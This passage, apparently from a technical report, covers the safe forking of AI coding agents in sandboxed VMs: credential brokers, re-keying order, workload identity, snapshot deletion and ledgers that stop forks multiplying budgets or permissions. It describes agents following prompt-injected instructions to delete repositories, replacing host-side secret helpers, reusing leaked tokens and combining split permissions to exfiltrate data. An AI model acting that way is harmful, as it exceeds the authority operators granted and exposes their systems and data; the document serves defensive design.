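Docker's statement that credential values never enter the virtual machine therefore applies only to credentials that its proxy fully manages. A developer can also turn on an OAuth setting that sends the real token into the sandbox. Even in clone mode, where the agent works on its own copy of a repository, it can read `.env` files in the original. It can't change those files, but it can repeat a password from one in the transcript.

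### When the broker itself fails

A broker concentrates the risk. An attacker who takes control of it could get the secrets of every agent that uses it and read the traffic it decrypts. A fault in the broker can also stop all the forks at once, even if each has its own credentials.

The broker's host therefore needs more protection than any one sandbox. On Linux machines without a password store, Docker saves secrets in a file that any program running as the same user can read. Docker also tells users to keep the programs that fetch secrets outside any folder the sandbox can write to. Otherwise, an agent could replace one of these programs, and Docker would run the replacement on the host.

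A broker should refuse a request when it can't find the right secret. OpenShell, for example, returns an HTTP 500 error when it can't resolve a placeholder, which keeps the placeholder out of the outside service's logs. But the error looks like a server fault, so the agent may keep retrying.

A broker that works correctly can still add a valid token to a harmful request. If a fork follows instructions on a malicious web page to delete a repository, it doesn't need to see the token, because the broker adds it. A broker that checks only the destination would allow an agent to delete repositories as well as open pull requests. Infisical says operators can limit an agent to particular types of request and web paths, so they could allow only the pull requests.

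## How can a fork be given new keys safely?

Re-keying replaces a fork's inherited credentials with new ones that belong only to that fork. A credential broker leaves fewer secrets to replace, but it still needs a way to recognise each fork. The order of the steps matters because a fork may create the same key as its siblings if it generates one too early, or act as the original if it connects to the network too early.

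### When re-keying is due

A restored machine doesn't always need new keys. If an administrator restores a crashed server from a backup, users expect to log in as before, and a new SSH host key would trigger a warning for all of them.

The generation identifier can't show whether a second copy of the machine is running, because the host changes it after a restore or a disaster failover (a switch to a standby copy when the main site fails) as well as after a clone. A change shows only that there has been a break in the machine's history. Brooker and colleagues treat finding the right ID for the machine itself as a separate problem for the wider system.

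Linux developers discussed this in October 2020, when Amazon proposed a driver for the identifier. Alexander Graf of Amazon asked what should happen to values that software had created before the snapshot, such as the SSH host key. Horn (2020) replied on the kernel mailing list that a machine normally shouldn't replace its host key after a restore, and that a server certainly shouldn't lose it at every failover. But Horn thought a new key might be a good idea after someone imports a public image.

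Horn wanted the host to report what kind of event had occurred, or the management software to ask the user. An SSH setting could let the administrator choose, but Horn thought that "still would not be particularly pretty".

Refreshing entropy is a simpler decision than replacing keys, because a restored machine always needs it, even if it is the only copy.

| Event | Refresh entropy? | Replace long-lived keys? |
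|---|---|---|
| Reboot, pause or live migration | Not for this reason | No |
| Rollback, with no other copy running | Yes | No, if nobody can start the snapshot again |
| Disaster failover | Yes | No, if the old machine can't return |
| Fork of an agent that keeps running | Yes | Yes, in the fork |
| Several machines from one template | Yes | Yes, in each machine |

An operator who keeps the old keys after a failover assumes that the old machine is gone, but it may only have lost its network connection and could come back later. The migration scheme of Zhao and Zhao carries the same risk. An operator can unblock the old host by confirming that no other copy is active, but the software doesn't check with the other host, so the protection fails if the operator is wrong.

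### The procedure

For a fork that needs its own keys, a safe order is:

1. The host starts the fork in quarantine, with no outbound network and no new work arriving.
2. The host tells the software inside that it is running in a copy, and gives the copy a new instance ID.
3. The kernel refreshes its random number generator, and then the libraries refresh theirs.
4. The fork discards its inherited credentials, open connections and unfinished actions.
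5. The fork creates a new key pair, and the host confirms to an issuer that the public key belongs to this instance.
6. The issuer gives the fork new credentials.
7. The operator's software tests the new credentials and checks that the inherited ones are gone.
8. The host opens the network.

The quarantine needs a narrow exception so the fork can reach the issuer. The host can relay messages between the fork and the issuer, which leaves the fork with no route to anything else.

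Part of step 4 is easier before the snapshot. In the slides for AWS's 2024 talk, Babis Chalios calls the generation identifier a "post-mortem" mechanism because it changes only after the copy exists, when sensitive data may already be in transit. He proposed quieting the machine first. In his prototype for systemd, the machine finishes or closes its sensitive work, the host takes the snapshot, and normal operation resumes only after every component has been notified of the restore. A component that isn't ready can delay the move into the quiet state or the return to normal operation.

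Some agent software already discards inherited connections when it forks. *BunshinRL* (2026), a system for training agents in copied workspaces, restores connections between programs inside a workspace but closes those to outside servers, and each fork then opens new ones. If two forks continued the same connection, the server couldn't determine which fork owned it or how to order their messages, and the forks might repeat an action that had already taken effect.

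*Agent libOS* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do, drops actions the model requested but the software hadn't yet carried out. It also checks the fork's inherited permissions against current records and removes any that are revoked, expired or limited to a number of uses. This fits Zheng and colleagues' rule that a used credential must stay used. Otherwise, re-keying could give a fork a new copy of an approval that had already been used.

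### If the key comes before the entropy

If the three forks of the coding agent create their SSH keys before reseeding their random number generators, the issuer may certify one public key under three names, and each fork can then sign as either of the others. Nothing fails, so the procedure appears to have worked until someone compares the keys.

In some identity systems, forks with the same key would also have the same name. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a proposal for agents that work across organizations, uses the SHA-256 hash of an agent's public key as its identifier. Under that scheme, forks with the same key are the same agent, even if the host has assigned them different instance IDs.

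An issuer can easily catch exact duplicates by refusing any public key it has certified before. This doesn't make it safe for a fork to create a key from the copied state, because someone with the snapshot might still be able to calculate that key.

### If the network opens first

Fresh entropy doesn't protect a connection whose keys already exist. Horn gives the example of AES-GCM, a common way to encrypt TLS traffic. It combines each message with a stream of key bits using XOR, which gives 1 if two bits differ. The key bits depend on the connection's key and a value that must never repeat under that key.

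A fork inherits both, so its next message uses the same key bits *k* as the original's next message. If the fork sends *m*₁ and the original sends *m*₂, someone watching the network sees

*c*₁ = *m*₁ ⊕ *k*

*c*₂ = *m*₂ ⊕ *k*

XOR of the two removes *k*. If the fork's message is a standard one that the attacker can guess, such as a notice that the connection has timed out, the attacker can calculate the original's message:

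*m*₂ = *c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂ ⊕ *m*₁

With four bits, let *k* = 1011, *m*₁ = 0110 and *m*₂ = 1100. The attacker sees *c*₁ = 1101 and *c*₂ = 0111. XORing these gives 1010, and XORing that with *m*₁ gives 1100, which is the original's message, so the attacker needs only one packet from the fork to recover it.

Software inside the fork can't fully close this gap, because the host could take the snapshot after a program checks for a copy but before it sends its message. Systems generally can't create, use and discard a value in one indivisible operation, so Brooker and colleagues conclude that something outside the machine must hold the machine back until the refresh is complete. Until then, the machine shouldn't use connections, change storage or have any other outside effect.

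They suggest building re-keying into health checks. A load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, normally sends them only to servers that have reported themselves healthy, so the operator can require a server to re-key before it does so. That suits cloud functions, which act only when a request arrives. An agent in the middle of a task can send requests without receiving one first, so the host also has to block its outbound traffic until it has new keys.

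The fork also has to close its old connections before the quarantine ends. TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, resends data that the other side hasn't acknowledged, so a message stopped by the quarantine could otherwise leave the machine as soon as the host opens the network.

### How a fork proves that it is new

At step 5, the fork needs its first new credential but has nothing unique to show the issuer. A password or private key from the snapshot can't distinguish the fork from its siblings, because they all have the same one. A challenge from the issuer can't either, because every sibling can calculate the same answer from the copied state. Fresh randomness would make the answers differ, but a thief running a stolen snapshot can generate random numbers too.

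The evidence therefore has to come from the host, which knows which machines it started. SPIFFE is a standard for giving identities to running software, with names such as `spiffe://example.org/coding-agent`. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, a review of about 80 sources, describe how its main implementation, SPIRE, issues them:

1. An administrator registers an identity along with the properties that a program must have to receive it.
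2. A SPIRE program runs on each machine, and other programs ask it for an identity without presenting a secret.
3. SPIRE looks up the caller's properties, such as its user ID, the hash of its container image, its account in the Kubernetes cluster software or the cloud provider's data about the machine.
4. If they match the registration, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate or signed token.

The program can then exchange this document for other credentials. Otsuka and colleagues note that version 1.21 of HashiCorp's Vault accepts it directly, so a program can fetch its secrets without a Vault password.

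Forks need more care than ordinary programs because they share most of these properties. Three forks of one container have the same user ID and image hash, so if the administrator registered only those, all three match and receive the same name. The registration has to include something the host assigned to only one fork, such as an instance ID. SPIRE's local program should also run outside the part the operator copies, since a full-memory fork would otherwise include that program and its credentials.

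Otsuka and colleagues also warn that such an identity shows which process is calling but not what it will do next. If the original agent read malicious instructions before the snapshot, each fork will still have them in its conversation when it passes every check and receives valid credentials.

### Whether identity proposals mention clones

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposed treating agents like other running software. The IETF's working group on workload identity adopted the draft and had replaced it with its own version by September. According to the IETF's July text, the proposal applies existing standards such as OAuth and defines no new protocols. It can therefore separate forks only where those standards already do.

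Otsuka and colleagues reviewed an earlier version in April, when its security section still read "TODO Security". That version included signed proof tokens, which have the same weakness as DPoP when a fork copies the private key. It also tied credentials to an agent's owner, which doesn't distinguish the coding agent's three forks because they have the same owner.

The US standards institute NIST published a concept paper on agent identity in February 2026. It focuses on five areas: authentication, authorization, proof of who did what, protection against prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads) and governance. Cloning isn't one of them, although it makes authentication and proof of who did what harder.

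Otsuka and colleagues write that nobody can enforce the uniqueness of an agent without tying it to hardware. That seems too strong when the operator controls every host, because each host's record of what it started is enough to tell the forks apart. Hardware matters more when someone might start the snapshot on a machine outside the operator's control. Even then, a security chip may identify only the machine, in which case it can't distinguish two forks running on it.

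### Lambda's start-up hook

AWS Lambda MicroVMs carry out part of the procedure. AWS's *Running and using MicroVMs* describes hooks, which are web addresses inside the customer's application that Lambda calls at set moments. After a machine starts from an image's snapshot, Lambda calls the `/run` hook with the machine's ID and up to 16 KB of data for that machine alone. The application can then reset anything that should be unique. Lambda forwards no outside requests to the machine until the hook returns a success code.

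AWS suggests using the data for session tokens or for the location of a secret in its Secrets Manager. Passing the location is safer, because a token would be in the machine's memory from the start, so any later memory snapshot would contain it.

A different hook, `/resume`, runs when a suspended machine continues. The application can therefore replace its keys after `/run` and keep them after `/resume`, which is much of what Horn asked for in 2020. AWS still recommends refreshing credentials on resume, presumably because they may have expired during the suspension.

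The gate covers only incoming requests. Background processes continue from the snapshot, and AWS doesn't describe any block on what they send while `/run` is working. A customer could route outbound traffic through a private network and block it there until the hook finishes. The hooks are also optional, and AWS can't tell whether an application that returned the success code has replaced its keys.

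### Arbor

Arbor is a small open-source project that runs agents in Firecracker machines, and it publishes the most explicit re-keying sequence for agent forks. According to Arbor's website, each fork starts in quarantine with all outbound traffic blocked and with the tokens for connecting to its terminal cancelled. Arbor then:

1. gives the fork a new identity epoch, a number that separates its sessions from those of other workspaces
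2. replaces its session tokens
3. signs its preview links again
4. revokes its permissions to use secrets and issues new ones
5. refreshes its entropy over a direct channel from the host

Arbor marks the fork as ready only after that. Like other credential brokers, Arbor's proxy on the host holds the real API keys, so step 4 changes the proxy's records and the keys don't enter the fork.

Entropy is refreshed last here, which looks like the mistake described above. This order does no harm if services on the host create the new tokens, as Arbor's design suggests, because they don't use the fork's generator. But a program inside the fork could create its own key during the first four steps. Refreshing entropy first would remove that risk without adding work.

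| Step | Lambda's `/run` hook | Arbor |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Holds incoming requests only | Blocks outbound traffic |
| Notice of the copy | Sends the machine's ID | Assigns a new identity epoch |
| Entropy | Kernel and a patched OpenSSL | Refreshed as the last step |
| Inherited credentials | Left to the application | Replaces those that Arbor manages |
| Test before release | Left to the application | None listed |

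The sequence doesn't mention keys that the agent stored itself. Arbor's example downloads a repository from GitHub over SSH, which normally requires a private key. If that key is a file in the workspace, all three forks in the example would apparently still have it when Arbor marks them as ready.

According to the website, the infrastructure enforces the protection on every fork. But the sample request in Arbor's README turns on quarantine and re-keying with separate settings, which suggests that a caller could leave them off. The README marks the feature as complete, yet it lists integration tests for forking and re-keying among the contributions wanted. The project had published no releases, and nobody appears to have tested the sequence independently. The design is useful, but its effectiveness is unproven.

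Mitos (2026), another open-source project, avoids some of the cleaning. By default it blocks forks of a running sandbox that holds secrets, and it supplies credentials when someone claims a sandbox instead of storing them in the snapshot. Presumably it tracks only the secrets it supplied, so it could miss a token that the agent obtained by logging in. Its developers advise against using it to run untrusted code in production for now, and say it has had no external security review.

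Refreshing entropy and completing the handshake with the host add little delay. Brooker and colleagues measured about 11 microseconds to refresh a library's random number generator from the Linux kernel. Mitos reports a median of about 27 milliseconds to start a prepared sandbox, including a check that the copy is correct. Brooker acknowledges in *Lambda Snapstart, and snapshots as a tool for system builders* that reopening secure connections takes longer, which uses up some of the time the snapshot saved.

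### What to do with the original's credentials

After the forks have new keys, the original and the snapshot still have the old ones. The operator can let the original keep the old keys, rotate them (replace them and then revoke them) or revoke them outright.

Keeping the original's credentials makes sense when they are hard to change, as with a server's SSH host key, and the operator controls both the forks and the snapshot. This relies on every fork having deleted every copy, which an outside service can't verify. Revoking the credentials without replacing them makes sense if the original has finished its work or they may have been stolen. For a working agent with a bearer token, rotation is usually better. The original should receive its new token after the snapshot, so that the snapshot doesn't contain it.

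*Signed RL Environments* (2026) shows why rotating keys is harder than it sounds. In one of its test tasks, an agent must replace a leaked key. It has to create a new key, switch every program that uses the old key to the new one, check each program and only then revoke the old key. If it revoked the old key too early, any program still using it would stop working.

The instructions in the task's repository were written when only one service used the key. Now an exporter has it in encoded form, the build system has it in two places, and a scheduled job and a start-up script also contain it. The grader counts a check as passed only if the service accepted a request made with the new key, and doesn't rely on the agent's report.

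Shared keys make this situation common. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 45.6% of organizations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities. An operator whose agents share a key with other software has to find everything else that uses the key before revoking it after a fork.

### Old tokens in the transcript

Re-keying a fork replaces the credentials in its files and memory, but the conversation may still contain the old token. The coding agent printed its GitHub token while debugging, so the model in each fork can read it and might paste it into a command. If the token still works, GitHub will treat the fork as the original despite its new credentials.

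Masking the token in the saved transcript helps but may miss a copy. Revoking the token at GitHub makes every copy useless, whether or not anyone finds it. If a service can't revoke a token early, the operator can block the fork's access to that service until the token expires.

Once the old token is revoked, a fork that tries it gets an authentication error. The fork may respond as the original did, by printing its environment variables, which would put the new token in the transcript. It could help to add a short note to the conversation telling the model that it is a fork, that the old token no longer works and that it shouldn't print the new one. The model may ignore the note, so it is safer to use a broker that gives the fork only a placeholder for the token.

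### When re-keying fails halfway

A fork that fails any step should stay in quarantine. Because the snapshot still exists, deleting the fork and starting another is usually easier than repairing it. Zhao and Zhao's software follows a similar rule for migration and does not activate an agent whose import is incomplete.

If the issuer creates a token but the reply to the fork is lost, the token still works even though nobody is using it. The operator should have the issuer record each token under the fork's instance ID, so that deleting the fork also revokes everything issued to it.

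Time limits can also interrupt the procedure. According to AWS's *MicrovmHooks*, the customer can set a timeout of 1 to 60 seconds for the `/resume` hook. An application that waits for a slow issuer could run out of time, but it shouldn't report success just to avoid the limit.

When a fork gets new keys, it should save a note of this that includes the instance ID supplied by the host. If the operator later forks that fork, the copies inherit the note, and any copy with a different ID repeats the procedure, much as cloud-init does for servers. Without the ID in the note, the copies would skip the procedure. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations (2026)* applies the same principle to permissions, and never treats two agents as one merely because their contents match.

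### Deleting the snapshot

The snapshot still contains the old credentials after every running agent has new ones. Anyone who restarts it gets another fork with the old credentials, so the operator should delete the snapshot when nobody needs it.

The operator may not be able to delete the snapshot right away. According to Arbor's README, Firecracker keeps reading a restored machine's memory from the snapshot file, so the file must stay available while the machine runs. Arbor also keeps one copy on a fast local disk and another in remote storage, and the operator would have to delete both.

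Snapshots can depend on one another too. *BunshinRL* stores each snapshot as a list of changes from its parent, so restoring a later one means reading the earlier ones first. If the first snapshot contains a password, deleting later snapshots won't remove it, and the first can't be deleted without breaking those that depend on it.

An operator can encrypt each snapshot with its own key and destroy that key afterwards, which makes every copy of the snapshot unreadable at once. Mitos offers this as an option. Because deletion may have to wait until the last fork stops, the operator should revoke the old credentials first.

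### Re-keying the three coding agents

Suppose the operator wants three full-memory forks, A, B and C, while the original keeps running. The original has a GitHub token, *T*₀, in both its environment and its transcript, and an SSH key in a file.

1. **Prepare the original.** The operator's software waits until no `git push` is running, closes the connections to GitHub and takes the snapshot.
2. **Start the forks in quarantine.** The host gives each fork its own instance ID, registers all three with the issuer and blocks everything except messages to the issuer.
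3. **Refresh entropy.** The host adds fresh random bytes to each kernel and forces a refresh. It then restarts the programs that have generators of their own.
4. **Remove what the forks inherited.** Each fork deletes the SSH key and login files, cancels unfinished commands and masks *T*₀ in the transcript. The shell and the agent program have to restart, because a running program keeps the environment variables it started with.
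5. **Create new keys.** Each fork makes an SSH key pair. The issuer checks each request against the host's record and confirms that the three public keys differ.
6. **Issue new tokens.** The issuer obtains a separate GitHub token for each fork, *T*_A, *T*_B and *T*_C, and another, *T*_O, for the original.
7. **Move the original.** The operator replaces *T*₀ with *T*_O and the old SSH key with a new one, confirms that GitHub accepts both, and revokes the old pair.
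8. **Test the forks.** The host sends a harmless request to GitHub with each new token, and one with *T*₀, which GitHub should refuse.
9. **Open the network.** The host releases each fork that has passed.

Suppose the reply containing *T*_C never arrives. The host keeps C in quarantine while A and B start work. The issuer revokes *T*_C. The host deletes C and starts fork D from the same snapshot with a new instance ID. D still inherits *T*₀, which GitHub no longer accepts.

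While the forks work, GitHub's audit log records a different token hash for each agent. If B pushes bad code, the owner can identify B from the log and revoke *T*_B without stopping the other three agents. When the last fork has finished, the operator deletes the snapshot and revokes the forks' tokens.

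## How much of the original's authority should each fork get?

Giving each fork new credentials lets a service tell the forks apart, but it doesn't limit what they can do together. If an agent may spend 100 units, and its operator forks it in two and gives each fork its own credentials and the full budget, the forks can spend 200 units between them.

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Genliang Zhu and Chu Wang, October 2026) begins with this case. The agent in the example also holds the only slot for running in production, and after the fork two agents run there. Checking each fork separately misses both problems, because neither fork has more authority than the original had.

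The operator can copy the original's grant (the record of what the original may do and how much it may use), divide what remains of the grant, or give a fork no authority until someone issues a new grant.

### When each rule makes sense

Giving each fork a full copy of the original's authority works when the total across forks doesn't matter or when something else limits it. *When, Which, and What to Fork* (Wang, Kassem and Barker, 2026) runs batches of 64 or 128 copies of a coding agent on one task, because a single attempt often fails. Each agent may take 150 steps, but agents that start from a checkpoint another agent saved at step *d* get only the remaining 150 − *d*.

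Together the agents can take far more than 150 steps. This is harmless here because the operator has already chosen how many agents to run, and the limit only stops any one of them from running too long. Dividing the 150 steps among 64 agents would make the batch useless, because each agent would get about two steps and the earliest possible checkpoint is at step 3.

Operators can usually copy permission to read as well. Three forks that read the same repository change nothing in it.

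Dividing the original's authority among forks suits anything that runs out or should happen only once, such as money, paid requests, production slots and approvals. Forks with separate shares can't overspend, even if they misbehave.

A new grant makes sense when a fork will do a different job or work for someone else. If several people start from a sandbox that one user configured, they shouldn't inherit that user's spending limit. But somebody has to approve each new grant, which is impractical by hand for a batch of 64 forks. New grants can also still duplicate authority, because a manager might approve 100 units for each of two forks without noticing that the total is 200.

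Narrowing the forks' permissions doesn't remove the need to divide the budget between them. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that two agents can hold the same narrow permission and both spend the last dollar. Idempotency keys don't prevent this either, because they stop a service from carrying out the same request twice, and the two forks are sending different requests.

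### The cost of dividing too early

The operator has to divide the budget before anyone knows which fork will need it. Suppose the operator gives each of the three coding agents $20 from a $60 budget. Two of them give up after spending $5 each. The third is close to a fix that would cost $35, but it has to stop at $20 even though the other two have $30 left between them.

*Fork-and-Flush* (2026) describes a way to reduce this waste for agents that do research under a fixed computing budget. Four agents start from empty workspaces, and each gets about 6% of the budget to explore. The system keeps the best one and discards the others. The remaining agent continues alone until 33% of the total budget has been used. The system then forks it and repeats the selection process, and does the same at 66%.

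With four branches per round and a total budget of 100, each round uses 24, or 6 per branch. The line of work that wins all three rounds gets 6 + 9 + 6 + 9 + 6 + 10 = 46, compared with 25 under an equal split. The other 54 goes to branches that the system discards. This suits experiments that an operator can score quickly and discard, but not payments, which can't be discarded.

Another way is to take unspent money back from idle forks. The danger is that the money may not be unspent. In an example from Zhu and Wang's budget paper, a user authorizes two payments, and agents A and B get one each:

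1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment, but the reply is lost.
3. The controller waits, decides that A has failed and gives A's share to B.
4. B makes another payment.
5. A's payment goes through after all, so the agents have made three.

Waiting longer doesn't fix this, because the controller can't distinguish a failed payment from a late one. The paper proposes keeping A's share charged until the payment service confirms the payment or proves that it can no longer happen. If the service can do neither, the operator has to write the share off.

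The operator could instead keep one shared counter outside the forks. No allowance would then sit unused in a fork that doesn't need it, but every fork would have to reach the counter before spending. If two forks lose contact and each has a record of one remaining unit, they may both spend it. Zhu and Wang prove that agents can safely keep spending while cut off from each other only if each already has a share that no other agent can use. One fork can also use up everything on a shared counter, as with a shared rate limit, so there is a case for separate shares even when the counter is always available.

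Sajjad Khan's *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 cases in which agents overran their budgets, and proposes a budget that a program can hand over but not duplicate. The compiler for the programming language Rust enforces this by rejecting code that uses the same budget twice. This prevents mistakes inside one running program, but a full-memory fork can still duplicate the budget. The host copies the memory after the program has been compiled, so the compiler's checks don't apply.

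### A ledger for generations

The model in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* keeps the budget in a ledger outside the agents. A broker sits between the agents and outside services, as a credential broker does, and checks the ledger before allowing an action.

Zhu and Wang call each authorized lifetime of an agent a generation. A generation's identity depends on a hash of the agent's contents, including its code and settings, as well as the generation's parent, the grant it descends from and a sequence number that the ledger never reuses. Two forks with identical contents are therefore separate generations, and each has its own allocation, which lists what it may do and how much it may spend.

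When an operator asks for a fork, the ledger checks that the original is active and that nobody has revoked it or an ancestor, then works out what the original has left. It also requires approval for each child from someone the proposer doesn't control, so an agent can't certify its own forks. If the children's allocations fit within what is left, the ledger retires the original and activates all the children in one indivisible transaction. Even after a crash, either the original is active or the children are, so they can never both spend the same money.

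The budget rule is

*c* + Σ *b*ᵢ ≤ *B*

*B* is the root grant, the amount the family started with. Each *bᵢ* is the amount a live generation has left, and *c* is everything the family has spent, including what retired generations spent.

Suppose the root grant is 100 and the original has spent 30. The operator forks it into A, with 40, and B, with 30:

| Event | Spent | Live allocations | Total |
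|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fork | 30 | Original 70 | 100 |
| Fork into A and B | 30 | A 40, B 30 | 100 |
| A spends 15 | 45 | A 25, B 30 | 100 |
| B spends 20 | 65 | A 25, B 10 | 100 |
| The operator rolls B back to the fork | 65 | A 25, B′ 10 | 100 |
| The operator revokes A | 65 | B′ 10 | 75 |

The proof that the total never exceeds *B* follows the same steps. Spending moves an amount from a live allocation to *c*, which leaves the sum unchanged. A fork replaces one allocation with several that add up to no more than the original. Retiring or revoking a generation removes its allocation and does not change *c*. No operation under the same grant increases the sum, so it stays within *B* however many times the agents fork.

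### When the original keeps running

Operators often let the original agent keep running after a fork. In this model a fork always retires the original, so an original that keeps running must re-enter as one of the children. In the example, A could be the original, with the same memory and half-finished work but a new identity and 40 units instead of 70.

This takes little extra work if the operator is replacing the original's token anyway. It also separates what the agent did before the fork from what it did afterwards. If the original read malicious instructions before the snapshot, the operator can revoke the old generation and stop everything that descends from it. The operator can also revoke only A and leave B running if the original goes wrong after the fork.

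The ledger charges a request to the generation that was active when the broker accepted it, even if the outside service finishes after the fork. If the original's program then sends the identical request again with the same ID, the broker returns the earlier receipt without charging twice, but a new request under the old identity fails.

### Revoking a whole family

If each fork has its own GitHub token, revoking B's token stops B but not the forks that B has since made. Zhu and Wang deal with this by giving every generation a marker. A child carries its own marker and those of all its ancestors:

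*A*(child) = *A*(parent) ∪ {child's marker}

To revoke a generation, the operator adds its marker to a permanent list. The broker refuses any new request from an agent carrying a listed marker, so the operator doesn't have to find or contact the descendants. Even an agent that has been offline for a month is refused the next time it tries to act.

Retiring a generation doesn't put its marker on the list, so retiring the original at the fork doesn't affect its children. Revocation can't undo actions that the broker has already accepted. It also doesn't stop a fork from using GitHub if the fork has its own working GitHub token and can contact GitHub without going through the broker.

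### What a rollback or a new grant can restore

When the operator rolled B back, B's files and memory returned to their state from when B had 30 units. The ledger recorded the restored agent as a new generation, B′, with a new sequence number and B's remaining 10 units. The old approval records don't work for B′ because they name a different generation.

The rule limits the damage from repeated payments but doesn't prevent them all. In the ACRFence experiments, restored agents made the same payment again with a new reference number. B′ could do that here with any payment of up to 10 units, because the repeat would reach the ledger as a new request that fits the budget.

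After the operator revokes A, 25 units are neither spent nor allocated. B′ can't receive them, even though the total would still be only 100, because a successor may never receive more than its predecessor had left. Any additional units must come from a new root grant from outside the family. The ledger accepts one only when no generation in that population is active, so the operator would have to retire B′ first. A poor initial division is therefore quite hard to correct.

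A new root grant starts with nothing spent, so the family's spending over several grants can exceed 100. A separate permanent ceiling limits how much live authority the population can have at any moment, but not how often someone issues a new grant.

### Permissions that two forks both need

Budgets are easy to divide, but all three coding agents need permission to push code. The general model handles this by limiting how many agents may hold a permission at once. If the grant allows three holders, each fork can have one share.

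The prototype is stricter and lets only one active generation hold each permission, so it would not give "push code" to all three forks. An operator could presumably avoid this by defining a separate permission for each fork's branch, but would have to do so in the original grant. Separate permissions may be good practice, since they also stop one fork from overwriting another's branch, but the operator would need to know roughly how many forks there will be.

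### What the tests covered

The prototype made the expected decision in all 32 test cases, allowing 14 requests and refusing 18. Zhu and Wang ran each case through two interfaces, one using direct calls and the other a message queue, and all 64 replays matched. Both interfaces use the same ledger, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the ledger's rules are right.

A separately written checker provides better evidence. It accepted the records of all 64 runs and rejected all 28 records that the researchers had altered. They recalculated the enclosing hashes after each alteration, so the checker couldn't reject a record just because a checksum was wrong.

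They also compared the ledger with simplified versions of other rules:

| Rule | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Accept actions while the session is live | 14 of 32 |
| Refuse any agent whose contents have changed | 18 of 32 |
| Revoke along delegation links | 23 of 32 |
| Check each new generation against a fixed ceiling | 29 of 32 |
| The full ledger | 32 of 32 |

The score of 29 overstates how well the fixed ceiling, which is essentially the rule of copying the grant, handles forks. Most of the cases concern changes to an agent's code or settings, and only two concern forks or chains of successors used to multiply authority. Copying a budget to siblings is one of the three cases that the fixed ceiling gets wrong.

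None of the 14 requests that the ledger should allow is a fork. One of 12 additional checks does include a permitted fork. In that check, the family had spent 25 of its 100 tokens, and the live agents had the remaining 75. In another check, an agent spent 90 tokens and its successor could spend only the last 10.

The researchers also interrupted the program at 16 points while it replaced one generation with another. It recovered to the old state 12 times and to the new state four times, and never left both generations active or both inactive. None of these interruptions happened during a fork. Tests with two public self-modifying agent projects, OurArk and the Darwin Gödel Machine, also used only one successor each.

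The guarantees hold only if every relevant action passes through the broker and the broker correctly identifies what each action does. The prototype doesn't authenticate callers, so it can't verify that a request naming generation B comes from B. A deployed version would need the separate keys from the re-keying procedure. Without them, A could presumably use B's share by giving B's identifier.

### Fork rules in Agent libOS and L3M

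*Agent libOS* uses different rules for budgets and permissions. A fork doesn't inherit revoked, expired or limited-use permissions, so it doesn't receive an approval for one payment. Other permissions can pass to every fork, and the system doesn't count how many forks hold them.

Budgets work more like a shared account. Agent libOS reserves a fork's budget from what its current parent has left, and counts each use against the agent and all its ancestors. If a parent may make 100 model calls and two forks under it make 60 and 40, neither fork can make another. These budgets cover resources such as model calls, bytes and processor time, but not money, so two forks could each make a large payment while staying within them.

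In a test with 33 scripted tasks, the complete system allowed no unauthorized actions. With the fork checks removed, it allowed one, and one task failed the safety test. The checks evidently have some effect, but a single failure is too little evidence to tell how often they would matter in practice.

L3M, a system for running agents that Amazon researchers released in September 2026, limits each fork's permissions separately. A fork receives the source agent's conversation up to a chosen point and permissions no broader than the source's (Eisenach, George and colleagues, *L3M*, 2026). Ten forks could each hold a full copy of the source's permissions without breaking that rule.

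L3M has a rule for dividing budgets, but it applies when an agent starts an ordinary child. The parent lends the child "fuel", counted in model calls, and cannot lend more than it has left. A parent with 100 calls that lends 40 to one child and 30 to another has 30 left. The parent keeps running and gets each loan back when the child retires. This avoids both the forced retirement and the stranded shares of Zhu and Wang's ledger.

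It is unclear from the description of forking whether a fork borrows fuel in this way. If a fork instead got a copy of the source's limit, the two together could use twice that limit. Eisenach and colleagues have proved the budget bound only for a single batch of loans. They say a further proof is needed for later loans and returns, when a system might mistakenly give back fuel that a child had already used.

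Retiring an agent in L3M also retires every agent below it in the tree and deletes their grants. Unlike Zhu and Wang's permanent list, L3M removes the descendants' authority one agent at a time, starting with the deepest.

### Dividing permissions that combine

Dividing permissions among forks can fail even if no two forks share a permission. Suppose the original could read customer records but couldn't send data outside the company, except for routine status reports. The operator lets fork A read the records and fork B send the reports. If A passes a record to B, the two can together send customer data outside the company, which the operator never authorized.

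Zhu and Wang propose authorizing complete actions. For example, sending customer data to an outside address is one action, and a single generation must have permission for all of it. This requires the broker to identify the text B is sending as coming from a customer record, and the proofs assume that it can.

*Agent libOS* tries to track this by labeling data. Messages between agents keep their labels, so passing a record through a sibling doesn't make it look harmless. L3M relies more on limiting contact. By default, an agent can write to its ancestors and the agents below it, but not to its siblings.

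Eisenach and colleagues also describe splitting work between an agent that can read private source code and a researcher that can use the internet. If everything the first agent sends is padded to a fixed total of *k* bytes and the two have no other channel between them, the researcher can reveal at most 8*k* bits about the code, however many web pages it visits. L3M doesn't yet enforce this limit.

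The bound also depends on the researcher starting with no knowledge of the code. A fork of the private agent wouldn't qualify, because its transcript would already contain the code that the original had read. Revoking the fork's permission to read the files wouldn't remove that code from the transcript, so the operator would need to fork from a snapshot taken before the original read it, or start a new agent.
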